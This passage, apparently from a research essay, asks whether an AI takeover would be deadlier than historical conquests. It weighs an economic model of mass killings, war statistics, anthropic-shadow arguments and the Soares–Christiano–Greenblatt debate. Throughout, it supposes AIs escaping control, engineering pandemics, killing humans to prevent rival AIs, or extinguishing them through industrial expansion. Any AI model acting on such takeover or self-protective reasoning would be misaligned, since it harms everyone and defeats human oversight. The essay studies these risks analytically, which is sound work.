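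| Situation | Winners' revenue if they kill no one | If they kill all the losers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30.4 | 32 |
| Half as much income from natural resources | 22.8 | 22 |
| Everyone is twice as productive | 45.6 | 44 |
| λ is 0.3 instead of 0.6 | 35.2 | 32 |

The strong benefit from exterminating the weak only in the starting case. More productive people are worth more alive, and without much oil there is little to gain from killing those who would share it. With no natural resources at all, the strong never benefit from killing the weak in this model.

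The last row gives the strangest result, that the winners have less reason to kill the losers when they can get away with giving them less. The economists conclude that foreign pressure on a brutal government to treat a minority fairly could make a massacre more likely, unless that pressure also prevents killing.

In the model, a government also kills either no one or as many people as it can. In the starting case, killing 5 people leaves the winners slightly worse off than killing none, killing 10 leaves them where they began, and each death after that adds to their income. A government that can kill only a few people before other countries intervene will therefore kill no one.

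### How good is the evidence?

*Strategic Mass Killings* counts about 50 mass killings since the Second World War, with 12 to 25 million civilian deaths. Between 1960 and 2000, mass killings accompanied 50 of 152 civil wars but none of 23 wars between states. The paper's explanation, based on its model, is that two countries at war do not share a budget, so reducing the loser's population does not give the winner a larger share.

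The economists also tested the model statistically, by comparing countries and by tracking which ethnic groups suffered massacres or forced resettlement over time. The published version of *Strategic Mass Killings* (2015) reports that oil, gas and diamonds play the predicted role. The 2010 version also found that autocracy, which many earlier studies had linked to mass killing, was no longer a significant predictor once the economists accounted for the tendency of killings to continue over time and for other factors those studies had left out.

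*Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, Hoeffler's survey of statistical studies, finds that governments and rebels who rely on civilians for resources are less likely to commit atrocities against them. Those who get money from foreign governments or from selling natural resources depend less on civilians. This is close to Wolfe's point about labour but rests on a different kind of evidence.

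The effects of oil are hard to study, however, because countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways, some of which could be the real cause of the violence. In *No Extraction without Representation*, Hunziker and Cederman (2017) note that a growing number of sceptics attribute the apparent link between oil and civil war to faulty research designs. They tried to avoid the problem by using geology, since no government can choose where oil-bearing rock lies, and they defend a link between oil and secessionist wars. They studied war rather than mass killing, but similar doubts could apply to research on mass killing.

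A deeper objection is that killers often want something other than money. The economists quote the sociologist Michael Mann, who wrote that every case of ethnic cleansing involves material interests. Even if that is true, it does not make those interests sufficient. Nazi Germany murdered millions of Jews while it was desperately short of workers, which makes little sense as a way to increase its income. Leader Maynard (2014), in *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, describes six recurring ways in which ideology makes killing seem justified to the killers, and his book *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) develops an ideology-centred account of mass killing. In the economists' model, every group wants the same thing, so the model cannot explain why two governments with the same incentives behave differently.

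This objection is especially important for AI. Human groups at least share basic needs, so an economist who assumes that they want income will often be roughly right. An AI's goals would depend on how people trained it, and nobody can assume that they would resemble a government's. The model also leaves out killing during the war, and it is based on governments and rebels in the last few decades. It is still useful because it separates what the weaker side is worth alive from what the stronger side has to give up to keep it alive, a distinction that the word "advantage" obscures.

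### How an AI would differ from a conqueror

Under both explanations, severity doesn't depend directly on how far ahead the stronger side is. If AI would be deadlier than Cortés, the reason probably lies in other differences between them. The table gives a judgement on each of the main differences. "Severity" here includes deaths during and after the takeover.

| Difference from a human conqueror | Effect on the chance of human defeat | Effect on severity if humans are defeated |
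|---|---|---|
| No need for human labour | Raises it, once machines can do the work | Raises it |
| No need for a habitable Earth | Little | Raises it |
| No accidental disease | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Possible engineered disease | Raises it | Raises it, if the AI has a reason to use it |
| Less need for human allies | Raises it | Raises it |
| Fewer places to flee | Raises it a little | Raises it, if the AI wants people gone |
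| Possible concern for humans learned in training | Lowers it | Probably lowers it |
| Larger capability gap | Raises it | Could go either way |

**Labour.** The Spaniards could not have run Mexico's farms and mines without the people who lived there. An AI with capable robots would not need human workers, so they could not stop it by going on strike. It would also lack a conqueror's usual reason for keeping its subjects alive. In the economists' model, T falls to zero, and the winners no longer lose anything by killing.

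*But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, uses the decline of horses to make this point. It argues that an AI indifferent to humans would destroy them. Soares says humans still keep cows because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful than a cow. He thinks a capable enough AI could turn the matter in people into something more useful to it.

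But an AI that no longer had a reason to keep people alive would not necessarily have a reason to kill them. It would also need people at first. If it killed most humans while they still ran its power stations and made its chips, it would probably be destroying itself. Until machines could replace those workers, the AI would be in much the same position as the Spaniards.

**A habitable Earth.** Human conquerors had to breathe the same air and eat food from the same soil as the people they conquered. An AI would need electricity, materials and a way to get rid of heat, but not breathable air or farmland. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, imagines an industrial expansion so large that it boils the oceans or takes the biosphere apart for energy and material. This would probably happen after an AI had won, so it would do little to help it win, but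 it could make the result much worse. No human conquest is a precedent for it.

If Barnett was right that the Spaniards won the Americas because of epidemics, an AI would lack their most important advantage. It carries no germs, so it would also be unlikely to cause a catastrophe like Mexico's by accident. But an AI that knew enough biology might be able to design a pandemic that couldn't infect it. The Spaniards spread disease by accident, and it killed people whose work and tribute they wanted. An AI would be choosing to kill, and would presumably do so only if mass death helped it. While it still relied on human workers and allies, a pandemic would kill them too.

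Greenblatt points out that the more AIs escape human control, the more likely it is that at least one of them would gain from mass death and cause it. A single AI with a secure lead might have no such motive.

Cortés had to keep his native allies alive and reasonably willing until he had won. An AI that could fight with machines alone would be harder to stop, because humans could not defeat it by persuading its allies to change sides. It would also have less reason for restraint, as Hoeffler's survey suggests. In Kokotajlo's picture of takeover, however, the AI wins by getting people to obey it. Such an AI would need human allies as much as Cortés did, at least for a while, and Greenblatt thinks this could be a reason to kill fewer people. The protection may not last, since the Spaniards later turned on their allies, although they ruled them rather than exterminating them.

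**Places to flee.** *Strategic Mass Killings* opens with a threat by Thomas Jefferson that an enemy tribe would be "exterminated, or driven beyond the Mississippi". The paper treats the two as equivalent because both remove the losing group, although people who are driven out can survive. After an AI takeover of the whole planet, there might be nowhere to drive people to and no outside power to rescue them or threaten to intervene. An AI that wanted humans out of the way would then have to confine or kill them. An AI that did not care where humans lived would have no reason to do either. Killing all humans would also be much harder than killing everyone on a small island, because humans live almost everywhere.

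**Concern for humans.** People train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing and then try to make them helpful and harmless, whereas nobody raised the conquistadors to serve the Aztecs. Moral training doesn't guarantee restraint, since the conquistadors had also learned that murder was wrong. If the AI's training works, it may never try to take over, which lowers the chance of defeat. If the training works only in part, an AI that takes over anyway might still have a little concern for humans.

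Soares doubts this because he thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it safe altogether. If humans fail badly enough to lose control, they have probably failed at that too. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on Soares's essay that minds form preferences in messy ways, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. People, for example, spend money to protect animals they will never see.

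Partial success could also go wrong. Greenblatt thinks there is a small but not negligible chance that an AI would pick up some strange preference about humans in training and kill them or change them beyond recognition to satisfy it. A commenter on his notes imagined an AI that fills its computers with crude simulated humans who praise it all day. Attention to humans in training still seems more likely to make a takeover less deadly than more deadly, but there is little evidence either way.

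### Why a larger advantage could mean less killing

A fortiori arguments from conquest rely most on the capability gap. The argument that AI would be deadlier than Cortés because it would be further ahead works only if a larger gap increases the killing as well as the chance of defeat. Christiano and Greenblatt give reasons to think that a larger gap might reduce the killing.

Christiano grants that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. To make people give in, such an AI might have to threaten them with mass death and then carry out the threat. Even after it won, killing them might be its only reliable way to stop them from fighting back. He calls this motive a "rounding error" for a very powerful AI, because such an AI could make humans harmless with a tiny fraction of its resources. Another commenter suggested that it could assign several AI police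 officers to every human without noticing the resources used.

Greenblatt agrees that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because it would be harder for them to make victory nearly certain otherwise. An AI that had seized only part of the world's power might also exterminate people to protect what it held. He adds that weak AIs could kill many people in failed attempts, even though these would not count as takeovers. A more capable AI would presumably fail less often, or wait until it could win easily.

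The economists' model leads to a similar result by another route. λ stays above zero partly because the losers might rebel again. A weak AI would face that danger, so it might have to leave humans some share of power or resources, and it could keep more for itself by reducing their number. A very powerful AI would not face that danger and could set λ to zero. If human labour were also worthless to it, its income would be E however many people it killed. In the model, it would then have no reason either to kill people or to keep them alive.

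Evidence on whether stronger human groups kill more is mixed. *Strategic Mass Killings* cites research by Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay showing that mass killing is more likely in civil wars when guerrillas are strong and have popular support. Governments in that position kill out of weakness, because they have not found another way to beat the guerrillas. But the same review reports that rebels kill more civilians when they are strong relative to the government, and again after they win battles. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel used the phrase "absolute power kills absolutely" to sum up his own research on governments.

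These findings can fit together if killing rises with power at first and later falls. A very weak group cannot kill on a large scale, while one with a moderate lead can and may feel that it has to. A group with an overwhelming lead could kill easily but might not need to. None of these governments or rebels had anything like the lead that a superintelligence could have, so we don't know whether killing would fall at that extreme. It might not, because in Rummel's evidence people with almost complete power over others have often killed them for reasons that had nothing to do with military need.

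If Christiano and Greenblatt are right, the death toll in Mexico is not even a lower bound, because treating it as one assumes that a greater advantage never makes the outcome less severe. A very powerful AI might subjugate humanity more completely than the Spaniards subjugated Mexico and still kill a smaller share of people.

Soares argues that even a powerful AI could have a reason to kill humans rather than rule them, because humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival. He thinks killing humans would be easier than building a surveillance system they could never outwit. This motive seems strong early on, while people still control many of the world's computers and chip factories. It is weaker once the AI controls all of them, because humans could hardly build a rival without computers, and an AI that can take the planet apart can probably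 also keep people away from data centres.

### Killing as a side effect

Soares's main argument is that an indifferent AI would use whatever was useful to it, including things humans depend on. This argument does not depend on fear. Forests and animals contain energy, the Sun contains far more, and the AI could take both. If it built enough machinery around the Sun to capture its light, the Earth would freeze, whether or not the AI wanted anything from the people on it.

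Greenblatt accepts the central point. He expects that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion. In that situation, a larger capability gap makes the harm worse, because only a very powerful AI could boil the oceans, while a weak one might build factories that poison a few rivers.

The same power would make it easier to protect people, however. A civilisation that can rebuild a planet can delay the work slightly or give humans somewhere safe to live. Death as a side effect is therefore most likely if the AI places no value on human survival, or if something stops it from acting on the small value it does place on it. Greenblatt suggests that the AI might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, or that it might never get round to protecting people, just as people and organisations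 often neglect easy tasks that they care about only a little.

Competition between AIs could have the same effect. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Delaying industrial growth by a few days would barely matter to AIs as a whole, but it might make one AI lose a war against another. Each AI could then have reason to seize resources that humans need to survive, even if all of them would prefer to leave people alone. Soares expects less of this because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead and keep any war short. They disagree about how far the strongest AI would be ahead of the others. That gap could be small even if all of them were far ahead of humanity, and we can't infer its size from a comparison with Cortés.

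## Is the worst known case a ceiling?

The worst known conquest is not a proven ceiling on the harm an AI might do, because no conqueror's advantage was as large as an AI's might be. But predictions about what an AI would want are speculative, and the historical record could still make a worse outcome unlikely. In a long history of conquest, nobody has ever exterminated humanity, or even a people of many millions.

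Even if no AI could do worse than the worst conquest, that ceiling would rule out extinction but very little else. The number of Moriori fell by 94% between 1835 and 1862, and the same percentage loss today would leave only about 500 million people alive.

### How likely is a new record?

Suppose a historian ranks nine conquests by the share of the weaker side that died, and a tenth is about to happen. If nothing distinguishes the tenth from the others in advance, each of the ten is equally likely to be the worst, so the tenth has a 1 in 10 chance of being worse than all nine before it (ignoring ties). In general, the chance that the next case exceeds the worst of n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). This holds for any distribution of severity, because it depends only on the ranking.

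Mexico, Peru, Guatemala, the Amazon, the Indian Ocean ports, the Canary Islands, Hispaniola, Tasmania and the Chathams are nine cases of conquest. On this reasoning, the next conquest has a 10% chance of being worse than all of them. Someone who knew only about Mexico would have to put the chance of a worse conquest at 50%, so a single precedent hardly sets a ceiling.

The 10% is only a rough guide. It depends on how many cases are counted, and with 99 instead of nine it would be 1%. The nine also include several that are famous for being so terrible, which makes an ordinary new conquest less likely to exceed them. And the rule gives the chance of a new record but not how much worse it would be. A conquest that killed 98% of the losing side would break the record and still leave survivors.

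The rule assumes that the new case is like the others, and a strengthening difference makes that assumption false. Suppose, for example, that a conquest by AI would be as severe as the worst of three ordinary conquests. That amounts to adding three new cases, instead of one, to the nine known cases. Each of the twelve is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance of a new record rises to 3 in 12, or 25%.

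Now suppose the difference makes AI less deadly, so that its conquest would be only as severe as the mildest of three ordinary ones. It would then set a record only if all three ranked above all nine past cases. There are 220 ways to choose three places out of twelve, and only one is the top three, so the chance falls to 1 in 220. Since a larger advantage could lead to more killing or less, 10% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for AI.

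### Wars beyond the record

Researchers have far more data on wars than on conquests. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They tested whether the conflicts behave like draws from a single probability distribution by looking at how often one set a new record. If they do, the second conflict has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a new record, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on, so the expected number of records in 565 conflicts is about seven. The actual sequence fitted this pattern reasonably well.

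In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the conflict that killed the largest share of the world's population was the wars of the Three Kingdoms in China, at about 19%. Most conflicts were tiny by comparison. When a few huge events account for so much of the total, the average of the recorded cases is usually too low, because most samples include too few of those events. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average for large conflicts is about twice the recorded one.

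Old death tolls are unreliable. Historians often give 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, but the real number could be a tenth of that, because the recorded fall in population may partly reflect the loss of officials who counted people. But Cirillo and Taleb's main results changed little when they varied the death tolls or randomly removed some conflicts.

Their model allows for a war that kills everyone because they set the upper limit on deaths at the world's population, the most any war could kill. They did not derive this limit from the data. They add that people now have the technology to reach it, whereas a war in ancient Italy could not have affected anyone in Australia.

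Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used a shorter but more reliable record of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, counting only battle deaths. The sizes of wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law. He estimated that the chance of such a war reaching at least x deaths is proportional to x^(−0.53), so each tenfold increase in x makes wars at least that large only about 3.4 times as rare.

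Clauset shows how strange such a pattern is by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now. Most people would be 17 cm tall, but one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people could pass many short ones and wrongly conclude that no giants existed.

The Second World War is the largest war in his data, with 16.6 million battle deaths. If the underlying pattern stays the same, he puts the chance of at least one war that large in any given century at 43%. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* reports his forecast for a war with a billion battle deaths, about 60 times as many as the Second World War. The median forecast wait is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of such a war within 400 years.

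The decades since 1945 do not show whether the pattern has changed. Only five large wars began between 1940 and 2003, compared with 19 between 1823 and 1939. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62% contained a stretch at least that peaceful. He calculates that the calm would have to last about another century to be convincing evidence of a change. A University of Oslo analysis of the same data reaches partly different conclusions, and measuring deaths as a share of world population makes a real decline look more likely.

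Forecasts far beyond the historical record depend heavily on the choice of curve. In earlier work with Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman, Clauset found no reason to prefer a power law for wars over some other curves, which can give very different chances of a war with a billion deaths. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the very largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts, perhaps because the public turns against them or because there are too many fronts and alliances to manage. Neither limit would obviously apply to an AI, which would not answer to voters and might be very good at logistics.

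In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) followed battle deaths year by year from 1946 to 2008 to see whether anything slows escalation. In general, a tenfold rise in deaths from one year to the next was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states showed a persistent risk of further escalation. The result for wars between states is less certain because the yearly data included only 22 of them.

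These studies are good evidence against treating the largest war so far as the largest possible, but much weaker evidence about AI. They count deaths across whole wars, not the share of a defeated people who died, and all the wars were between humans. A power law for battle deaths can't show what a victorious AI would do to people who had stopped fighting.

### What no human could have recorded

Another reason to be careful with the claim that nothing worse has happened is that if humans had ever gone extinct, no human would be here to record it. Anyone who looks back on history will find that humanity has survived so far, whether extinction was always very unlikely or humanity was just lucky.

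Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate risks from the past underestimate the deadliest ones, because only survivors can study the past. For example, 200 planets like Earth might each have a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given million years, with intelligent life surviving only 10% of eruptions. About 100 planets would have no eruption, and intelligent life would survive on about 10 of the other 100. Of the 110 planets that still had intelligent life, only 10 would have had an eruption. Scientists who estimated the risk from that share would put it at 1 in 11, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always wiped out intelligent life, no survivors would ever find one in their planet's past, however common eruptions were.

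In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but thinks this use of it is a mistake because it ignores the evidence that survival itself provides. Someone who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none has died of a heart attack. But if they had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for it. Thomas argues that a species with a long past should not assume it is in the position of the centenarians.

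An example shows how the two effects cancel out. Suppose a planet's records cover eleven periods and contain one eruption, which life survived. The chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, and an eruption is still fatal 90% of the time.

- **If we take survival for granted**, a single eruption fits the dangerous planet better, by about 4 to 1. Survivors on such a planet usually find few eruptions in their past, as Ćirković and colleagues say.
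- **But survival is itself evidence.** Life had only a 0.14% chance of lasting eleven periods on the dangerous planet, compared with 39% on the safer one. That favours the safer planet by about 280 to 1.

The combined evidence favours a risk of 1 in 11, the frequency of eruptions in the records, by about 70 to 1.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance and could have watched life there end. If she sees a long history with few eruptions, she should conclude that eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same evidence, so Thomas thinks they should draw the same conclusion. Philosophers disagree about how to reason when the number of observers depends on chance, and he expects some to reject this part of his argument. But his main point seems right, because a species that faced frequent deadly eruptions would probably not have lasted long.

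Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, took the selection effect more seriously but found that it usually made little difference. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping humans out each year, our chance of surviving that long would be roughly one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. They then allowed for the time it takes a species to develop science. In their simplest model, this changed the limit by less than a factor of two, even if science normally took billions of years to appear. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early, and so would have short histories. The selection effect becomes severe only if science needs a long and nearly fixed amount of time, which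 they consider implausible.

Others who accept the effect do not always draw alarming conclusions from it. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) estimates that the effect shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which still leaves at least millions of years. Turchin is more concerned that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so that even a small human action could trigger it.

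This dispute matters less for AI than for natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, which were the main concern of Ćirković and colleagues. Those hazards threatened people's ancestors for millions of years. No one has faced an AI capable of taking over the world, so surviving until now is not evidence that humanity would survive one, even if Thomas is completely right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise say that their reassuring limit does not extend to dangers our ancestors never faced. The fact that no conqueror could reach most of humanity until recently is also a much simpler explanation than observer selection for why none has exterminated it.

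### Extinctions that people can observe

One way around the selection effect is to use evidence that does not depend on the observer's survival. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) does this for catastrophes that would destroy whole planets. If these were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such events are rare.

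For conquest, other peoples and other species provide evidence of this kind. People can find the bones of moa and read eyewitness accounts of Steller's sea cow. More than 99% of all species that have ever lived are extinct, and people were still able to discover this. Similarly, if Cortés had exterminated all the Indigenous people in Mexico, Spanish chroniclers could have described it, so the survival of millions of them is real evidence about that conquest rather than a selection effect.

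So the selection effect can't explain away every precedent in which the weaker side survived. Someone who thinks AI would be deadlier than Cortés can't support that view just by saying that we can't see the worse cases.

Ordinary gaps in the record may hide a worse case. Historians know the Moriori death toll because survivors recorded it. If invaders had killed every member of a small people centuries earlier and left no written record, historians might never have heard of it. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that their data miss wars in the Americas before Europeans arrived. They doubt that historians have overlooked conflicts with a million or more deaths, at least in Europe, Asia and Africa. The missing cases therefore probably had smaller death tolls, but small peoples would have been the easiest for invaders to wipe out.

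### The last survivors

A better argument for a ceiling considers how an extermination would have to happen. Going from 90% dead to 100% looks very different from going from 80% to 90% when we count the people left alive, even though both steps are ten percentage points. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and an attack comes in waves, each of which kills nine tenths of those still living.

| Waves | Share of humanity killed | People left alive |
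|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 800 million |
| 2 | 99% | 80 million |
| 3 | 99.9% | 8 million |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 9 | 99.9999999% | 8 |

If each wave killed nine tenths of the people still alive, the first would cause nine tenths of all the deaths, but it would take about ten waves to kill everyone. Later waves would probably be less effective. The first would kill the people who were easiest to reach, so the survivors would more often be isolated, well supplied or, in a pandemic, immune. Disease would also spread poorly between small groups that never met.

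A killer would also have less reason to pursue the last few thousand people in remote places, who would own little worth taking and could hardly threaten anyone. In a war between humans, the fighting would probably stop long before that point, because armies need soldiers, food and working factories. A small remnant may also be able to recover. Ćirković and colleagues mention the possibility that the eruption of the Toba volcano, about 74,000 years ago, reduced humanity to around 1,000 people, from whom everyone alive today would then descend.

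This is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than mass death, perhaps much less likely. The reason is strongest for an AI that kills people to win a war, since such an AI could stop once the survivors were harmless. But an AI would not tire or run short of food as an army does, and after a takeover it could keep searching for survivors for decades if it had some reason to. It might not have to find everyone, since small, scattered groups can die out on their own, as the Neanderthals may have done.

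The argument also assumes that people die in separate waves and that survivors have somewhere to hide between them. If an AI's industry boiled the oceans or blocked the Sun's light, as Greenblatt and Soares imagine, the most isolated people would die for the same reason as everyone else. Some researchers have directly studied the technical question of whether an AI could do such things or hunt down the last survivors. Even if killing the last survivors proved impossible, the ceiling on deaths would be just below 100%, far above the losses in Mexico.

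## What has to be added to get from takeover to extinction?

An AI that had taken over the world would still need a motive for wiping out humanity and a way to reach everyone. The motive could be a wish to kill people or indifference to whether they survived something lethal it did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes extinction from the collapse of civilisation. A process that devastated the world's institutions would still need an additional mechanism to kill all the survivors.

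The conquest of Mexico is not evidence that a conqueror would want to kill everyone or would be able to, since the Spaniards wanted living subjects and never tried. The debate about motive has taken place mostly in essays and their comment sections, mainly among Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt.

### The argument from indifference

Soares's indifferent AI would use up what people need to live, because more energy and material would help it achieve almost any goal. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that the AI can take the Earth as well as the asteroids, provided that the Earth yields more energy than the AI uses to collect it. He is replying to people who often object that the rest of the solar system contains far more than the Earth does, so the AI could mine asteroids and leave humanity in peace.

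An AI might gain little energy by burning all life on Earth. Soares recalls an old calculation of his, which he has not rechecked, that burning the living things on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on that square metre. By that estimate, burning all the plants, animals and people on Earth would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. That would still be reason enough for a completely indifferent AI, because it would lose nothing it values.

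Trade would not necessarily save people either. David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives an example with hot dogs and buns, in which trading saves the more productive country one hour of labour in 26 and the less productive one five in 50. But Ricardo's result compares trading with not trading, and it assumes that both countries continue to exist. It does not show that the stronger country gains more from trade than from taking the weaker one's land. Europeans often traded peacefully with Native Americans, but many settlers gained more by taking their land than they would have by trading with them.

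Soares's other reason, that people might build a rival superintelligence, does not require indifference, because an AI that was mildly fond of people might still kill them to protect itself. But the resource argument leads to extinction more directly, since nobody could survive on a frozen planet, regardless of the AI's attitude toward people.

Indifference could also kill people slowly, without a war. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a future in which robots gradually become the main producers, consumers and voters. Solar panels then earn more than crops, so landowners cover the farmland with them. People protest, but they have little money and few votes, and most of them starve within a few years. Roughly the same thing happened to American horses, except that people stopped breeding them rather than the food running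 out. Critch and Tsimerman offer the scenario to people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and they do not say how likely it is. Their scenarios end with the death of "all or almost all" humans, so they can leave open what happens to the last few.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky set out their position in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In its online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone if the race to build it continues. They do not claim certainty. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend.

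That confidence depends on more than the argument about resources. Soares's essay explained why an AI that does not care about people would kill them. When readers pressed him on whether an AI would be indifferent, he replied that this was a separate question, and he accepted that his explanation was "not enough to carry the argument that we'll likely all die". That argument also needs the premise that AI is unlikely to care about people at all. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Only the first bears on what an AI would do with people after winning.

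### The price of sparing humanity

Christiano begins his reply to Soares by asking for numbers. He guesses that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion.

The fraction is so small because nearly all the resources an AI could ever use are in other star systems and galaxies. An AI that expanded as fast as it could would ruin the Earth's climate and kill a lot of people. Avoiding this might slow it down by about a month. Because the galaxies are moving away, that delay would put some resources permanently out of reach, but very few compared with what remains. Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in his notes for Redwood Research. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the total.

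He also distinguishes several things an AI could do for humans with so small a share of its resources. Preserving the Earth more or less as it is would take the most, though still probably less than a billionth. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. An AI that cared just enough to provide the shelters would spare humanity from extinction but leave it with almost nothing else.

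Christiano translates the fraction into money to show how little caring this would take. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. People collectively spend far more than that on things that matter only slightly to most of them, such as protecting obscure parts of the environment or honouring gods that few of them believe in. He thinks an AI with preferences even roughly as varied could easily devote a trillionth of its resources to the civilisation that created it.

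Yudkowsky disputes the inference that an AI would probably spare humanity because doing so would take few of its resources. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. The same share of the wealth of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman worth $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault will not send someone $77 merely because he can afford it; Yudkowsky says he would have to want to.

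Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system is no reason to think humanity is safe, but Christiano does not rely on that argument. He argues that when sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference decides whether it does so. He acknowledges that this also works in the other direction, because a slight preference for a world without humans would be enough for the AI to get rid of them. Despite the tone of the debate, the two sides therefore agree that an AI with all the power and no concern for people would probably let them die, and that an AI with a little of the right sort of concern probably would not.

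### Would an AI care even slightly?

Christiano's best evidence that an AI might spare us is the example of humans, the only highly intelligent species we know. He estimates that humans would devote more than a millionth of their resources to the interests of weaker creatures, at least a thousand times the share he thinks an AI would need to keep us alive. He adds that a mind with many separate preferences has many chances to end up caring about weaker creatures, and that developers train AI systems to imitate people, most of whom are at least somewhat kind.

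However, a single example is weak evidence, particularly when it comes from a species that evolved in small groups whose members depended on one another. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people pick up odd concerns from their surroundings partly because of peer pressure and their tribal past, which an AI would not share. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, they also doubt that a faint concern for people would survive once an AI started to examine and modify itself. One commenter in the same debate argued that AIs will build other AIs, perhaps over many generations, and that a small concern could easily disappear if it helps none of them to compete.

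Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue, though, that an AI would have to care about humans in exactly the right way. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise change them in ways it considered improvements. Or it might grant people's wishes without any safeguards until someone wished for the end of humanity. They also imagine an AI that enforces the moral views of the 2020s for ever, one that steers human development towards something it happens to like, and one that stores everybody in a simulation where the first person to master the system becomes a permanent dictator.

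These are good reasons to fear a world run by an AI that cares a little, but weaker reasons to expect extinction. The careless wish leads to extinction, but in most of the other cases people stay alive under a ruler they did not choose, which is subjugation, however strange. The argument that the target is narrow is strongest when the target is a future that people would want, and "somebody is still alive" is a much wider target. Soares has partly conceded this. He wrote in another exchange with Christiano that he had moved somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. He has also said that he is not arguing with high confidence against a small human future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo.

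Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Soares would say an AI had killed us if it replaced humanity with an improved copy. Greenblatt similarly counts people as dead if an AI changes them, without their informed consent, into someone extremely different. Under the definition of extinction used here, some of these outcomes would count, and others would count only if the altered creatures were no longer human.

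An AI might also spare people because someone else wanted it to. Greenblatt gives weight to the possibility that the AI will one day meet aliens who would pay for human survival. He also gives weight to acausal trade, in which the AI honours a bargain with distant beings it can never contact because it can predict what they would do in return. Soares regards a version of acausal trade as "mumbojumbo", though he finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens. Nobody has evidence about what aliens would want, so these possibilities mostly add uncertainty.

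*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also takes the opposite view to Soares's. It argues that the present course of AI development is likely to lead to a future in which humanity permanently loses control but lives comfortably on modest resources. It relies on the same two premises as Christiano, that sparing humanity would take few of an AI's resources and that the AI would care slightly about human welfare.

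### How Greenblatt gets to 25%

Based on these considerations, Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction, which he defines as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years. He expects about 50% of people to die on average if AI takes over. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

The largest part of the estimate concerns death as a side effect of industrial expansion, and he builds it up as follows.

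1. There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive.
2. There is a 20% chance that a small motive is not enough, because the AIs are impatient, are competing with each other, or never get round to acting on it. That leaves 85% × 80%, or about 70%, in which a small motive exists and works.
3. There is a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of what the AI cares about. Such a motive would usually overcome those obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to about 15%.
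4. The AIs might not want to expand quickly in the first place, which improves people's chances a little more.

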